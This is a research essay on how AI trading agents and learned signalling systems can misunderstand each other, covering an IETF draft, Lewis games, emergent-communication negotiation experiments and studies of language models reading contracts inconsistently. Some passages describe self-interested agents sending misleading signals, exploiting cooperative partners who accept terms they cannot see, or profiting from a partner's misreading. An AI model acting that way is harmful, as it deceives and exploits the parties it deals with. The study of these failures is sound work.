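Janz and colleagues propose that agents built on language models work out a translation in conversation. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not formally endorsed. The second version is dated 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027, and the IETF says such drafts should be cited only as "work in progress". Janz, Yu and colleagues (2026) presented it with a companion draft on shared reference vocabularies in *Reasoning Agents, Rethought Data Structures*, their slides for a research group meeting in Vienna.

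The proposal is for network management, where two systems often describe the same equipment differently. One standard, for example, represents an optical network as a single structure with several layers, while another represents each layer as a separate network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent writes out the ontology that is implicit in its own data format.
2. The agents discuss their differences. They can exchange descriptions, examples and counterexamples, consult reference works, or ask a human expert.
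3. They record the correspondences they have agreed on and generate a translation program from them.
4. They test the program before using it, and return to the conversation if it fails.

The agents use language models only to build the translation program, which then follows fixed rules. This saves the cost of running a model on every message. It would also give trading agents a definite translation of each term, whereas a language model might translate the same term differently between messages. But a mistake in a fixed rule recurs until someone notices it. Janz and colleagues warn that a wrong correspondence presented as certain does more damage than one openly marked as uncertain.

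An agent may also encounter a concept that its ontology lacks, as when a buyer asks for refurbished cameras and the seller's ontology has no concept for an item's condition. The draft lets the seller's agent refuse the concept, apply a fixed policy, ask a human, or add the concept to its ontology and record the change. Janz and colleagues prefer the last option if the descriptions are good enough. They require agents to report differences they cannot resolve instead of inventing a correspondence. In trade, adding the concept would not be enough, because the seller would also need to know which of its cameras are refurbished.

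The default test is a round trip, in which the agents translate a record into the other format and back, then check that the result is identical to the original. This can reveal lost information, as when "refurbished camera" becomes "camera" in the other format and comes back as "camera", so the test fails.

A round trip cannot detect a wrong translation that is reversible. If the program wrongly treats "Digital Cameras" and "Photo and Cameras" as the same, the buyer's order becomes an order for "Photo and Cameras" and then turns back into the original. Likewise, 90 euros can become 90 dollars and then 90 euros again. The program passes both tests, but the buyer still receives photo paper or the wrong bill. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that a correspondence "faithful in form can still be wrong" in use, but recommend round trips as the way to check for this too.

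Examples would be a better test for this kind of error. Both agents could sort the same sample of products, including tripods and photo paper, and compare which ones they count as digital cameras. The draft allows agents to exchange examples during the conversation but does not include this comparison in its default test. Its three use cases are sketches, with no experiments on how often agents would translate correctly. Janz and colleagues do not claim that agents could always do so without human help.

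## Signals whose meaning is learned from use

A program that translates between two catalogues starts with words that already mean something to each firm. Agents can also start with ungrounded signals, whose meaning is not fixed in advance by any rule, data or direct effect on the world, and learn to use them by trial and error. Researchers call this emergent communication. Two such agents can succeed at a task every time while interpreting every signal in opposite ways, so their success does not show that they understand each other.

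### Two conventions that work equally well

The philosopher David Lewis described the standard model of such signals in 1969. *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems* (2025) summarises his signalling game, in which only the sender sees the state of the world and only the receiver can act. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver chooses an action after hearing it. Each state has one action that both agents prefer, so their interests never conflict.

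Suppose a light is red or green with equal probability, the sender can send x or y, and the receiver can open or close a switch. Both agents earn a point if the switch is open when the light is red or closed when it is green. Two conventions always earn the point:

| | Light is red | Light is green |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 1 | sender sends x, receiver opens | sender sends y, receiver closes |
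| Convention 2 | sender sends y, receiver opens | sender sends x, receiver closes |

The sender has four possible rules, since it could also send x every time or y every time, and the receiver has four as well. Of the 16 combinations, two are the conventions in the table. Another two pair a sender that follows one convention with a receiver that follows the other, and these always fail. The remaining 12 succeed half the time because the signal or the action never varies.

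Neither convention has an advantage in the game. A pair that learns by trial and error settles on whichever happened to succeed early, and after that neither agent can gain by changing its rule alone. If two pairs learn separately and then swap receivers, there is an even chance that both had settled on the same convention and the swap changes nothing. Otherwise, both new pairs get every case wrong, although all four agents had perfect records before the swap.

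Two separate pairs are less likely to settle on the same convention when there are more states. A game with n states, n signals and n actions has n! perfect conventions, which is 120 for five states. If all are equally likely, two pairs will settle on the same one once in 120 times. If the pairs then swapped partners, each receiver would on average choose the right action for one state in five, which is no better than guessing.

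### Negotiating with invented symbols

Buyers and sellers, unlike the players in Lewis's games, usually want different outcomes. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested whether bargaining agents could learn to use ungrounded signals.

Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had secret values, between 0 and 10, for the three kinds of item. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, or accepted an impossible division, both got nothing. The researchers varied the limit at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit the agent that went first could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

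The agents had up to two ways to communicate. The proposal channel showed each agent the division the other proposed, and the game carried out any accepted proposal. The linguistic channel transmitted strings of arbitrary symbols that did not bind the sender and that the receiver could not check. When only the linguistic channel was open, each agent still chose a division on every turn but its partner could not see it, so an agent could accept terms it had never seen.

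Self-interested agents earned points only for their own items, while prosocial agents earned the sum of both agents' points. Both kinds were neural networks that learned only from these rewards.

In one game between self-interested agents with visible proposals, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and each strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. A's first proposal included four strawberries for itself, though only one existed. Both agents then reduced their demands, and B finally asked for four peppers and one cherry, leaving the rest for A. That division gives A 37 points and B 35, or 94% of the best possible total of 77.

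The average results, as a share of the best possible total, were:

| | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.81 to 0.95 (middle half of games) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Agents can score about 0.75 without negotiating. An agent that takes everything gets about 5 points per item on average, while giving each item to the agent that values it more yields about 6.8. Taking everything therefore achieves roughly 73% of the best total. The self-interested agents did something close to this when they had only symbols. One agent, which varied at random, took all the items, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol regardless of what was in the pool.

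The prosocial agents did use the symbols, but improved only from 0.95 to 0.99. Even without communicating, a prosocial agent that keeps whatever it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest to its partner would reach about 93% of the best total.

Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the agents' secret values from their messages. For prosocial agents, it predicted B's value for an item correctly 81% of the time but A's only 26%, where chance was 20%. B had learned to tell A which items it valued, and A to work out how to divide them.

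Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, but difficulties in training could explain part of their results. Prosocial agents with both channels had every reason to use the symbols, yet they scored only 0.92, which the researchers attribute to such difficulties. Agents can evidently ignore a useful channel for reasons other than self-interest. The agents also had no memory of earlier games. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated dealings would make symbols more trustworthy, because a partner could punish an agent whose symbols did not match its proposals, but they did not test this.

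The researchers did test what happens when one agent learns with many partners. In one version, agent A played against a community of ten, half of them prosocial. The prosocial partners developed useful symbols, but each used them differently. When the researchers ranked pairs of adjacent symbols by how often each partner used them, the correlations between partners ranged only from −0.23 to 0.27, even though all of them had learned with the same A. Frequencies alone don't establish what the symbols meant, but someone who compiled a dictionary from one partner's messages could not have relied on it to interpret another's.

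The 2018 experiment is now less useful as a model of how trading agents will talk, because agents built on language models can negotiate in English from the start. Research on learned signals has also moved on to a harder question. The guessing program showed that B's symbols contained information about B's values, but it could not show whether A would have used the same symbols in B's place. By 2025 researchers were measuring this directly.

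### Working out foreign words from a conversation

Most trading agents already have their own vocabulary and need to learn another agent's. *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment*, by Atencia and Schorlemmer, describes agents that do this without seeing each other's ontologies. Each agent has a script specifying which messages can come next at each point in a conversation. The agents share performatives such as "request", "inform" and "accept", but not the words that follow them.

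In the paper's example, a customer's agent opens by requesting "accommodation". The travel agent's script allows only two requests at this point, "flight" and "hotel", so it picks one. A wrong guess tends to make the conversation fail. One agent may receive a message that fits nowhere in its script, or each may wait for the other to speak. If both reach an endpoint of their scripts, they count the conversation as a success, and each records the matches it made. The next time "accommodation" comes up, the travel agent favours the match with the most recorded successes. The agents learn nothing from failed conversations, because they cannot easily tell which match caused the failure.

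Through conversation, agents can find matches that comparing the words alone would miss. Atencia and Schorlemmer ran three ontology-matching programs on a fuller version of the travel example. None matched "accommodation" with "hotel", and two matched "accommodation" with "account". In simulations with five randomly generated scripts, agents needed no more than 256 conversations to reach a success rate of about 80%. These simulations were easier than the travel example in one respect, because both agents followed the same script and the only mismatch was that each treated the other's words as foreign.

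The method assumes that a completed conversation is evidence of correct matches. The travel example contains a counterexample that the paper does not discuss. The final list of matches equates the customer's "signOut" with the travel agent's "nights", although the customer's word appears to introduce a checkout date and the travel agent expects a number of nights. The two words come at the same point in the scripts, and the method ignores the values that accompany them. A guest who wants to leave on the 14th could end up with a booking for 14 nights, and the conversation would still count as a success.

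Atencia and Schorlemmer suggest a stricter definition of success that also requires agents to fulfil their commitments, such as payments and deliveries. This definition would expose the 14-night booking, but only after the bill arrived.

*Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) describes agents that learn without a success criterion. The agents share rules about what either side may say, and they learn from whether each message fits those rules. In the running example, an English-speaking customer orders drinks from an Italian waiter, and one rule forbids ordering both beer and wine. For each foreign word, an agent keeps a weight for every possible translation. It raises the weight when the rules allow that translation at that moment and lowers it when they don't.

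A correct translation can seem to break a rule because of an earlier mistake. Suppose the customer orders water and the waiter takes this to mean "vino" (wine). If the customer then asks for beer, the waiter may wrongly reject "birra" (beer), since the rules forbid two alcoholic drinks. In an improved version of the method, the agent shares the blame between the two translations according to its confidence in each. Chocron and Schorlemmer measured how many conversations agents needed to learn a ten-word vocabulary to a score of 0.8, where the score combines precision and recall:

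| Number of rules | Simple method | With shared blame |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | not reached in 200 conversations | 139 |
| 8 | 187 | 87 |
| 10 | 101 | 57 |
| 12 | 47 | 33 |

Agents learn faster with more rules because each rule excludes some wrong translations. But if two words have the same role in every rule, agents can't learn to tell them apart, however many conversations they have. Suppose the seller's agent asks about an item's condition, and the rules allow the buyer's agent to answer "new" or "refurbished" in its own language. If the seller's agent confuses each answer with the other, every conversation will still follow the rules. Chocron and Schorlemmer avoid this problem in their simulations by giving the agents new tasks until the rules determine the translation of every word. They also assume that every word has exactly one counterpart in the other vocabulary, which is not true of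 headings like "Digital Cameras" and "Photo and Cameras".

### Perfect scores with opposite meanings

The 2025 framework paper that summarises Lewis's game also holds that researchers can measure shared understanding indirectly, by how well agents perform a task together. Its lead author, Nikolaos Kondylidis, later tested this assumption with Yaman and other colleagues in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025). They had pairs of simulated agents play Lewis's game with two states, red and green, and two actions, opening and closing a switch.

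The agents took turns as sender and receiver and invented their own signals. The sender never saw what the receiver did, the receiver never saw the state, and neither knew which action suited which state. Their only feedback was whether each round had succeeded. The researchers chose this extreme case to represent agents that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines.

Each agent kept two sets of totals. One recorded how much it had earned by sending each signal in each state, and the other how much it had earned by taking each action after hearing each signal. Nothing in the learning rule connected them. Messages from A to B and messages from B to A therefore amount to two separate games, and each can settle on either convention. If red requires an open switch, the two agents can end up like this:

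| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| When the light is red | sends x | sends y |
| When the light is green | sends y | sends x |
| After hearing x | closes the switch | opens the switch |
| After hearing y | opens the switch | closes the switch |

When A sees red, it sends x and B opens the switch. When B sees red, it sends y and A opens the switch. Signals for green also work in both directions, so the agents never fail. But if A received x, its own signal for red, it would wrongly close the switch. A never discovers this because it never receives its own messages.

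The agents can also draw false conclusions about the world. A uses x for red and closes the switch on hearing x. If it assumes that B uses x in the same way, it will conclude that red requires a closed switch. B will reach the same conclusion from its own use of y, so the two agents will agree on a false belief.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs averaged full reward, but their interpretation alignment, which measures how similarly agents use signals, averaged only 0.48 out of 1. In about 40% of runs, the sender would almost always have chosen the same action as the receiver, and in another 40% it almost never would have. If the two directions settle independently, the reversed pattern should appear in half of all runs, which is close to what happened.

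The researchers then changed who met whom and let the agents play another 10,000 rounds:

| Agents at the start | Reward | Interpretation alignment | Change | Later reward | Later alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 0.48 | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three, all of whom meet | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three, two of whom never meet | 0.99 | 0.68 | Those two start to meet | 0.71 | 0.76 |

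When a third agent joined a pair, the pairs that already used signals in the same way returned to full reward. The reversed pairs pulled the average down to 0.80. In a reversed pair, A sends x when the light is red and B sends x when it is green. The newcomer does not distinguish between senders, so whichever action it chooses on hearing x will be wrong for one of them.

Some of this failure may come from how the agents learned. Their random exploration ended after 5,000 rounds, and by the time the newcomer arrived, the original pair had accumulated large totals favouring their old habits. Agents that kept experimenting might have recovered. Even so, the newcomer only exposed the problem, since A and B had been using the signals in opposite ways for thousands of rounds.

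### Why three agents cannot keep up the reversal

If three agents all meet, use two signals and always succeed, they end up with shared meanings. A responds to signal x in only one way, so B and C must both send x for the same state. B also responds to x in only one way, so A and C must send it for the same state. All three therefore send x for the same state, and each responds to x with the action that suits that state. This argument does not apply to two agents, because A hears only from B.

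Kondylidis and colleagues propose that shared meanings require a population of at least three agents in which every agent can interact with every other. In one experiment, three agents were not enough because two of them never met. Those two dealt only with the third, so they could share one convention while the third used its reverse. The researchers also tested four agents in two groups of two, where each agent met only members of the other group. Agents in the same group never met, yet their signals were more alike (0.86) than those of the population as a whole (0.64).

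The second condition is stronger than necessary. By the same argument, five agents in a ring, each meeting only its two neighbours, would also have to share one convention if they always succeeded. A reversal can survive only if the population splits into two groups whose members never deal with others in their own group. Some markets have this structure, because buyers deal with sellers and rarely with other buyers.

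For larger populations, the researchers suggest using a team of three agents that have succeeded with one another in every possible state. Any other agent that always succeeds with a member of the team probably shares the team's meanings. Three agents take longer to train than two, partly because each pair gets only a third of the rounds. After 100 rounds, three agents averaged a reward of 0.36, compared with 0.60 for two.

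A developer who knows which action suits each state would not need the extra agents, because they could give an agent its own signal for red and check whether it opens the switch. Both reversed agents in the table would fail this test. But competing firms may not let outsiders run this test on their agents, and then a third trading partner may be the only check available.

The researchers report that both conditions also held in games with three states and three actions, and with unequal rewards. These games are all tiny compared with a contract. With three states, each direction has six possible conventions, so if the two directions settled independently, only one pair in six would share all its meanings.

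Full reversals are probably rarer in trade, because a buyer sees what arrives. If the sender in the game could see the switch, it could learn which action went with its own signal. But a trading agent can't see much of what its partner does with a message, as when Chopra and Singh's customer took a shipping message to be a refund.

### Agents with opposed interests

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, every agent earned the same reward as its partner, and none made a promise. When agents have opposed interests, ungrounded signals may never acquire a useful meaning. Suppose a seller knows whether a camera is new or refurbished and always wants the high price, while the buyer wants to pay the high price only for a new one. If the buyer learned to associate the signal x with new cameras, the seller would earn more by sending x every time. The buyer would then learn to ignore x. Cao and colleagues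 cite a 1982 theoretical result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that such communication breaks down once the two sides' interests differ enough.

Success is also a poorer test of understanding when interests conflict, because a misreading can benefit one side. Suppose the buyer's agent takes the seller's word for "refurbished" to mean "new". The conversation ends normally, the buyer pays too much, and under Atencia and Schorlemmer's method both agents record another success. A seller that notices the error has no financial reason to correct it. *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije, 2023) sets conditions that a task must meet before good performance can count as evidence of understanding, including that neither agent can do the task alone and that the agents have no conflict of interest. Most price negotiations fail the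 second of these conditions.

A third agent can still expose a mismatch between traders, but only if somebody reports the failures honestly. A rival seller has good reason to point out that a competitor's "new" cameras are refurbished, but less reason to report a misunderstanding that benefits every seller in the market.

Cooperative agents are also vulnerable when they accept terms they cannot see. In Cao and colleagues' community experiment, a self-interested agent that could exchange only symbols with prosocial partners got 97% to 100% of what it valued. When proposals were visible and the agent could not recognise its partners, it got 76% to 88%. Visible proposals protected the prosocial partners less when the agent could identify them, because it then got at least 95% whether or not proposals were visible.

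Self-interested agents did negotiate successfully when they exchanged proposals, which had a fixed meaning and bound the sender. This is the most encouraging result for trade, but it depends on both agents meaning the same thing by "four peppers", which the game ensured by having a single program count the peppers and hand them over. Two firms with separate catalogues can bind themselves to a deal for "twenty digital cameras" and still disagree about whether webcams count.

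## How language models read the same contract differently

Agents built on language models already share English or another natural language, so they don't have to invent signals or translate catalogues before they trade. A buyer's agent can ask whether webcams count as cameras. If sharing a language is enough, mismatch is mostly a problem of older software.

### The case that a shared language is enough

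Different companies train their models on overlapping collections of text, including much of the public web. Their training data therefore shares many sentences containing "delivered" and "refurbished", so the models are unlikely to interpret these words very differently.

The strongest evidence that models do share readings comes from *Generative Gap Filling*, by law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026). They took 119 recent commercial contracts, hid one clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Six models then chose among four possible outcomes. The models picked the outcome that followed from the hidden clause 87% of the time, and each model scored between 84% and 92%.

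All six models were right on 87 of the 119 contracts, or 73%. If each model had made its errors independently, all six would have been right on only about 45%. The actual figure was higher because the models tended to get the same contracts wrong. On five contracts all six were wrong, and on two of these they all chose the same wrong answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found the same tendency across more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

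Models that make the same error can agree on a wrong reading of a contract. In another of Arbel and Hoffman's tests, a tea company told its supplier that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. Models correctly concluded in 84 runs that the company had to pay, but none of those runs produced the right price. In 81 of them, the models chose the price in the contract's first section, although a hidden clause set a different one. Two trading agents built on these models would probably have agreed on the same wrong price.

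Models also tend to agree on questions that divide people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Where the grading regulation did not settle a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models matched or came close to the examiners' majority reading. This agreement makes a mismatch between two agents less likely, but an owner who holds the minority reading may have a mismatch with their own agent.

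*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) gives some evidence from real disputes on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events under written rules and holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes. Models that read the rules and looked up public information gave stable answers that agreed strongly with the voters' final decisions.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the more theoretical argument that neural networks represent things more alike as they grow, even when one processes text and the other images. Each network represents a word or picture as a list of numbers, and researchers can compare two networks by checking whether they place the same items close together. The paper suggests that all networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Language may matter little too, since *A theory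 of platonic representations in language models* (2026) notes that multilingual models represent a sentence and its translation similarly, especially in their middle layers, though they keep some language-specific information. If Huh and colleagues are right, each new generation of models should represent the concept of a camera more similarly, whoever builds them.

### Similar representations and different verdicts

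Later work has narrowed this claim. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike (similarity score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). An untrained network has learned nothing about cameras, so much of the similarity must come from the networks' shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a critique by Gröger and colleagues, who suggest that some of the reported convergence may be chance correlation.

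*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of the four models it tested reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms. The study takes this as a sign that the models had mostly learned which words occur together. "Shipped" and "delivered" often occur together, but a seller and a buyer can end up in a contract dispute over the difference between them.

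Even if two models converged completely, they could still reach different verdicts, because each must also decide where a category ends. Both could place a webcam at the same distance from a typical camera, but only one of them might count it as a camera. Where an agent draws the line may depend on instructions and documents from its owner, which the other agent doesn't see.

### Instructions, defaults and missing clauses

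Suppose both firms in the camera trade use the same model. In its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), the seller tells its agent to supply only what a contract expressly requires. The buyer uses its own system prompt to tell its agent to assume the usual terms of the trade. The contract does not mention batteries, so the buyer's agent expects them in the box and the seller's agent leaves them out.

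An agent's reading of a contract may also depend on which side it represents. Arbel and Hoffman gave models disputes over another set of contracts and asked, in separate sessions, whether one party should win and whether the other should. The same model's two answers were consistent about 85% of the time and contradicted each other in the remaining cases. A trading agent normally sees a dispute only from its own side, so its answer may reflect how the question was framed.

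When a contract has no clause on some point, models tend to assume that the usual rule applies. The six models that Arbel and Hoffman tested chose correctly 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the ordinary legal or commercial rule, but only 59.8% of the time when it reversed that rule. These figures are approximate because another model decided which clauses were ordinary. Two agents that assume the usual rule will agree only if they have the same idea of what is usual, which is less certain when their firms work in different countries or trades.

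A missing statement can also mean different things depending on how complete the document is. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, give the example of a software service that needs both passed tests and an approval before its release. The record shows that it passed the tests and does not mention an approval. They gave six models 192 such cases under three different rules, and every prompt stated which rule applied:

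| Rule for missing facts | Does the service have approval? |
|---|---|
| Anything missing is unknown | Unknown |
| Anything missing is false | No |
| Anything missing is false, but only for subjects on which the record is complete | No if the record is complete on approvals, otherwise unknown |

A model passed a case only if it answered correctly under all three rules. Llama 4 Maverick passed 99% of the cases and Llama 4 Scout passed 18%, although both come from Meta. The other four models passed between 28% and 78%. Since Maverick passed nearly every case, the questions were probably clear. Three of the other four models never treated a fact as false when it should have stayed unknown under the third rule. But they often answered "unknown" even when the prompt declared the record complete, and the best of the three, DeepSeek V4 Pro, got only 62% of these cases right.

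These results also bear on the argument that agents can ask for clarification. Belardinelli and colleagues ran a version in which the models could approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the record already justified a denial, five of the six models asked for more information between 21% and 46% of the time. An unnecessary question only wastes time, but it is a more serious failure for a contract when an agent doesn't ask about a word because it thinks the meaning is clear.

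Agents that handle long contracts often search the text and pass only the most relevant extracts to the model, a method called retrieval. The extracts may not show what was left out. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with questions such as whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. Answering "no" is justified if the phrase is missing from a complete index, but not if it is only missing from the top 20 search results. Models from three families often answered "no" from partial evidence when the text implied, but did not state, that it was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unjustified uncertainty. The problem persisted with real conference proceedings, though its size varied by model and prompt.

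In the camera trade, the buyer's agent might retrieve five passages about delivery and find no exception for holidays, while the seller's agent has the whole contract and finds an exception on the last page. This is a difference in what they observed, not a mismatch, but neither agent would know that the other had read different text.

### Ten insurance contracts and three models

*A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne, 2026) compares how three models applied the same ten synthetic life-insurance contracts to 58 scenarios. For each of the 580 contract-scenario pairs, a model had to decide whether the contract covered the scenario, denied it, or did not apply to it, and cite a supporting clause. In one scenario, the insured person dies by suicide 13 months after the policy begins. Only one contract covers this death, because it excludes suicide for the first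 12 months while the other nine exclude it for 24.

The researchers set the correct answers by describing every contract in a formal ontology and writing database queries for each scenario. They labeled a contract "not applicable" if the queries marked it as neither covering nor denying the scenario, typically because it had no clauses on the matter. An insurance expert who co-wrote the paper reviewed the contracts and scenarios.

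Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct label in 87.8% of pairs, ChatGPT-5.3 in 72.9% and Gemini 3 in 65.2%. Together, their answers looked like this:

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three correct | 283 | 48.8% |
| Two of the three correct | 203 | 35.0% |
| Mixed, with no correct majority | 55 | 9.5% |
| Unanimous but wrong | 33 | 5.7% |
| Complete disagreement | 6 | 1.0% |

Two agents avoid a mismatch whenever they give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. All three models agreed on 316 pairs, or 54%. The published counts imply that two of them picked at random would agree on 66% to 70% of pairs. An insurer's agent using one model and a customer's agent using another would therefore give different labels about a third of the time.

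The models disagreed most about a loan on a joint policy, which insures two people. In this scenario, the first of the two dies while the policy has an outstanding loan of 50,000 dollars at 5.5% interest, and the survivor and a trustee want to know what happens to the loan and how it affects the eventual payment. Only one of the ten contracts is a joint policy, so the correct label is "covered" for that contract and "not applicable" for the other nine. Claude labelled the contracts correctly and cited the relevant loan clauses. ChatGPT marked nearly all ten as covering the scenario, apparently because each pays something on death. Gemini marked most of them as denying coverage, and often cited only a general description of the product, such as "whole life insurance".

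The most common error was to treat a missing clause as a denial. In another scenario, a policy owner wants to borrow against the policy's value after one year. One of the contracts has no clauses about loans, so the correct label is "not applicable", but all three models answered "denied" and gave the missing clauses as their reason. The models made this kind of error 207 times across the benchmark. Mridul and colleagues think the models were applying a different rule to the text, not overlooking any of it.

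Although a customer has no right to a loan if the contract has no loan clause, a missing exclusion works in the customer's favour. In a third scenario, the insured person dies in a car accident while over the legal alcohol limit. Most of the contracts do not exclude such deaths, so the ordinary death benefit is still payable. Here too, many of the models' answers were "denied" or "not applicable", apparently because the contracts did not mention alcohol.

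### How much the "not applicable" label matters

The three models made 430 errors in 1,740 answers, and 333 of these were on pairs whose correct label was "not applicable". Many of these errors would not matter in practice, since a customer who cannot borrow is in the same position whether the insurer's agent calls the request "denied" or "not applicable". Mridul and colleagues merge the two labels when they define a gap in a customer's protection. If their scoring also merged them, just over half of the 430 errors would disappear and the models' average accuracy would rise from 75% to 88%.

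The remaining errors are more serious. In 126 answers, a model found cover in a contract that did not apply to the scenario. In another 53, a model denied a claim that the contract covered or accepted one that it excluded.

Some of the "correct" answers are also open to question. In the alcohol scenario, the beneficiary claims an accidental death benefit, which most of the contracts do not offer. The benchmark counts the scenario as covered because the ordinary death benefit is payable, but a careful reader could take the question to be about the accidental death benefit and answer "denied". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects more broadly that using models for legal interpretation assumes a single correct answer even in hard cases, such as whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The 54% agreement figure avoids this problem because it does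 not depend on which answer is right. However, the models had to choose among three labels, and they might have agreed more often if asked only whether the insurer must pay.

The ranking of the models is less reliable than the finding that they disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the contracts and the first version of the ontology, and the researchers produced the first scenarios with similar help from language models, so Claude's lead may partly reflect familiarity with its own phrasing. The contracts are also simpler than real policies, and the researchers used a single fixed prompt in each company's public web interface. Stronger prompts or newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, might give better results.

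The study has only one label from each model for each pair, so the results cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between the models and how much from variation within each model.

### One model that changes its answer

Distinguishing consistent differences between models from random variation requires asking each model the same question several times. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) did this with nine questions about a Chubb health insurance policy. One question concerned an off-duty police officer whose son bit him in the ankle. The policy excludes injuries that arise from police service, so it covers this one. DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong in all ten trials, while another model got it right in nine of its ten. The two models consistently read the exclusion differently, and at these rates would contradict each other 90% of the time.

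The pattern was different for a question about a self-inflicted injury, which DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly in three trials out of ten and the other model in one. At these rates, two firms that both chose DeepSeek-R1 to avoid a mismatch would get contradictory answers 42% of the time, compared with 34% if one of them had chosen the other model. Ten trials give only rough estimates of these rates.

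In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real court cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win. All three models sometimes chose different parties when asked the identical question again, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

Language models can also judge the same contract differently when the question is reworded. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 insurance scenarios that Waldon and colleagues had earlier put to people. They added a question modelled on a court case, in which a contractor's insurance covers "landscaping" and a child is hurt on a trampoline the contractor installed in a garden. They asked about coverage in nine ways, for example by offering "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or by asking whether the model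 agreed that the contractor was not covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario produced the same judgment under all nine wordings.

This result is weak evidence about the agents firms would use today. Most of the 15 models were small, and many had received no training beyond predicting text. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario when the researchers asked a plain yes-or-no question. The strongest model, GPT-4, gave the same judgment under at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the scenarios. Some of the wordings, such as asking whether the model disagrees that the contractor is not covered, would also confuse people.

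Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, ran a similar test on models available in October 2026. They used rules for counsellors instead of contracts, but many of the rules had the negations, conditions and exceptions that contracts are full of. They wrote each of 12 rules in four ways. One pair of versions stated the same requirement positively and as a double negative, and the other pair stated it with a condition and with an exception. Six inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then judged whether counsellors had followed the rules in written dialogues. The researchers measured how the verdicts changed when they repeated a request, reworded a rule or switched to another model:

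| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the same request again | Agreement of 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the model |
| The wording of the rule, with the same meaning | 11% to 15% of verdicts changed |
| The language of the rule, Korean or English | 11% to 16% of verdicts changed |
| The model, with one from another company | Average agreement of 0.745 with English rules and 0.687 with Korean ones |

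The agreement scores run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Five of the six models scored at least 0.85 against their own earlier answers when given the same request again, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement between models. Some of the rest came from how literally each model read the contract. When a client only hinted at a situation that triggered an exception, one model followed the literal wording in about 90% of its verdicts and another in fewer than half.

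In one case, a Korean rule stated that the counsellor must not finish without summarising. The counsellor had summarised, and Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted this but concluded that the counsellor had broken the rule. Someone who checked only whether the model had the facts right would have missed the error.

Models from the same company agreed with each other no more often than models from different companies did. Together with the gap between Meta's two Llama models, this suggests that the choice of model matters more than the choice of developer. Larger models may also be more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of comparable cases when the researchers reworded a rule. But it also reasoned at greater length than the other models, and almost a tenth of its verdicts were missing, so its size may not be the reason.

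Han and Kim measured only consistency, with no human judgments for comparison. Claude wrote all the rules and test cases, which may have helped the Claude models. Still, the test has an advantage over the insurance benchmark because nobody has to decide the right answer. If a model gives different verdicts on two rules that mean the same thing, at least one verdict must be wrong.

### Agents that negotiate an agreement and then act on it

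In all these tests, the models read texts that someone else had written. Two agents that negotiate their own contract might understand it better, since each has seen how the other argued for its terms.

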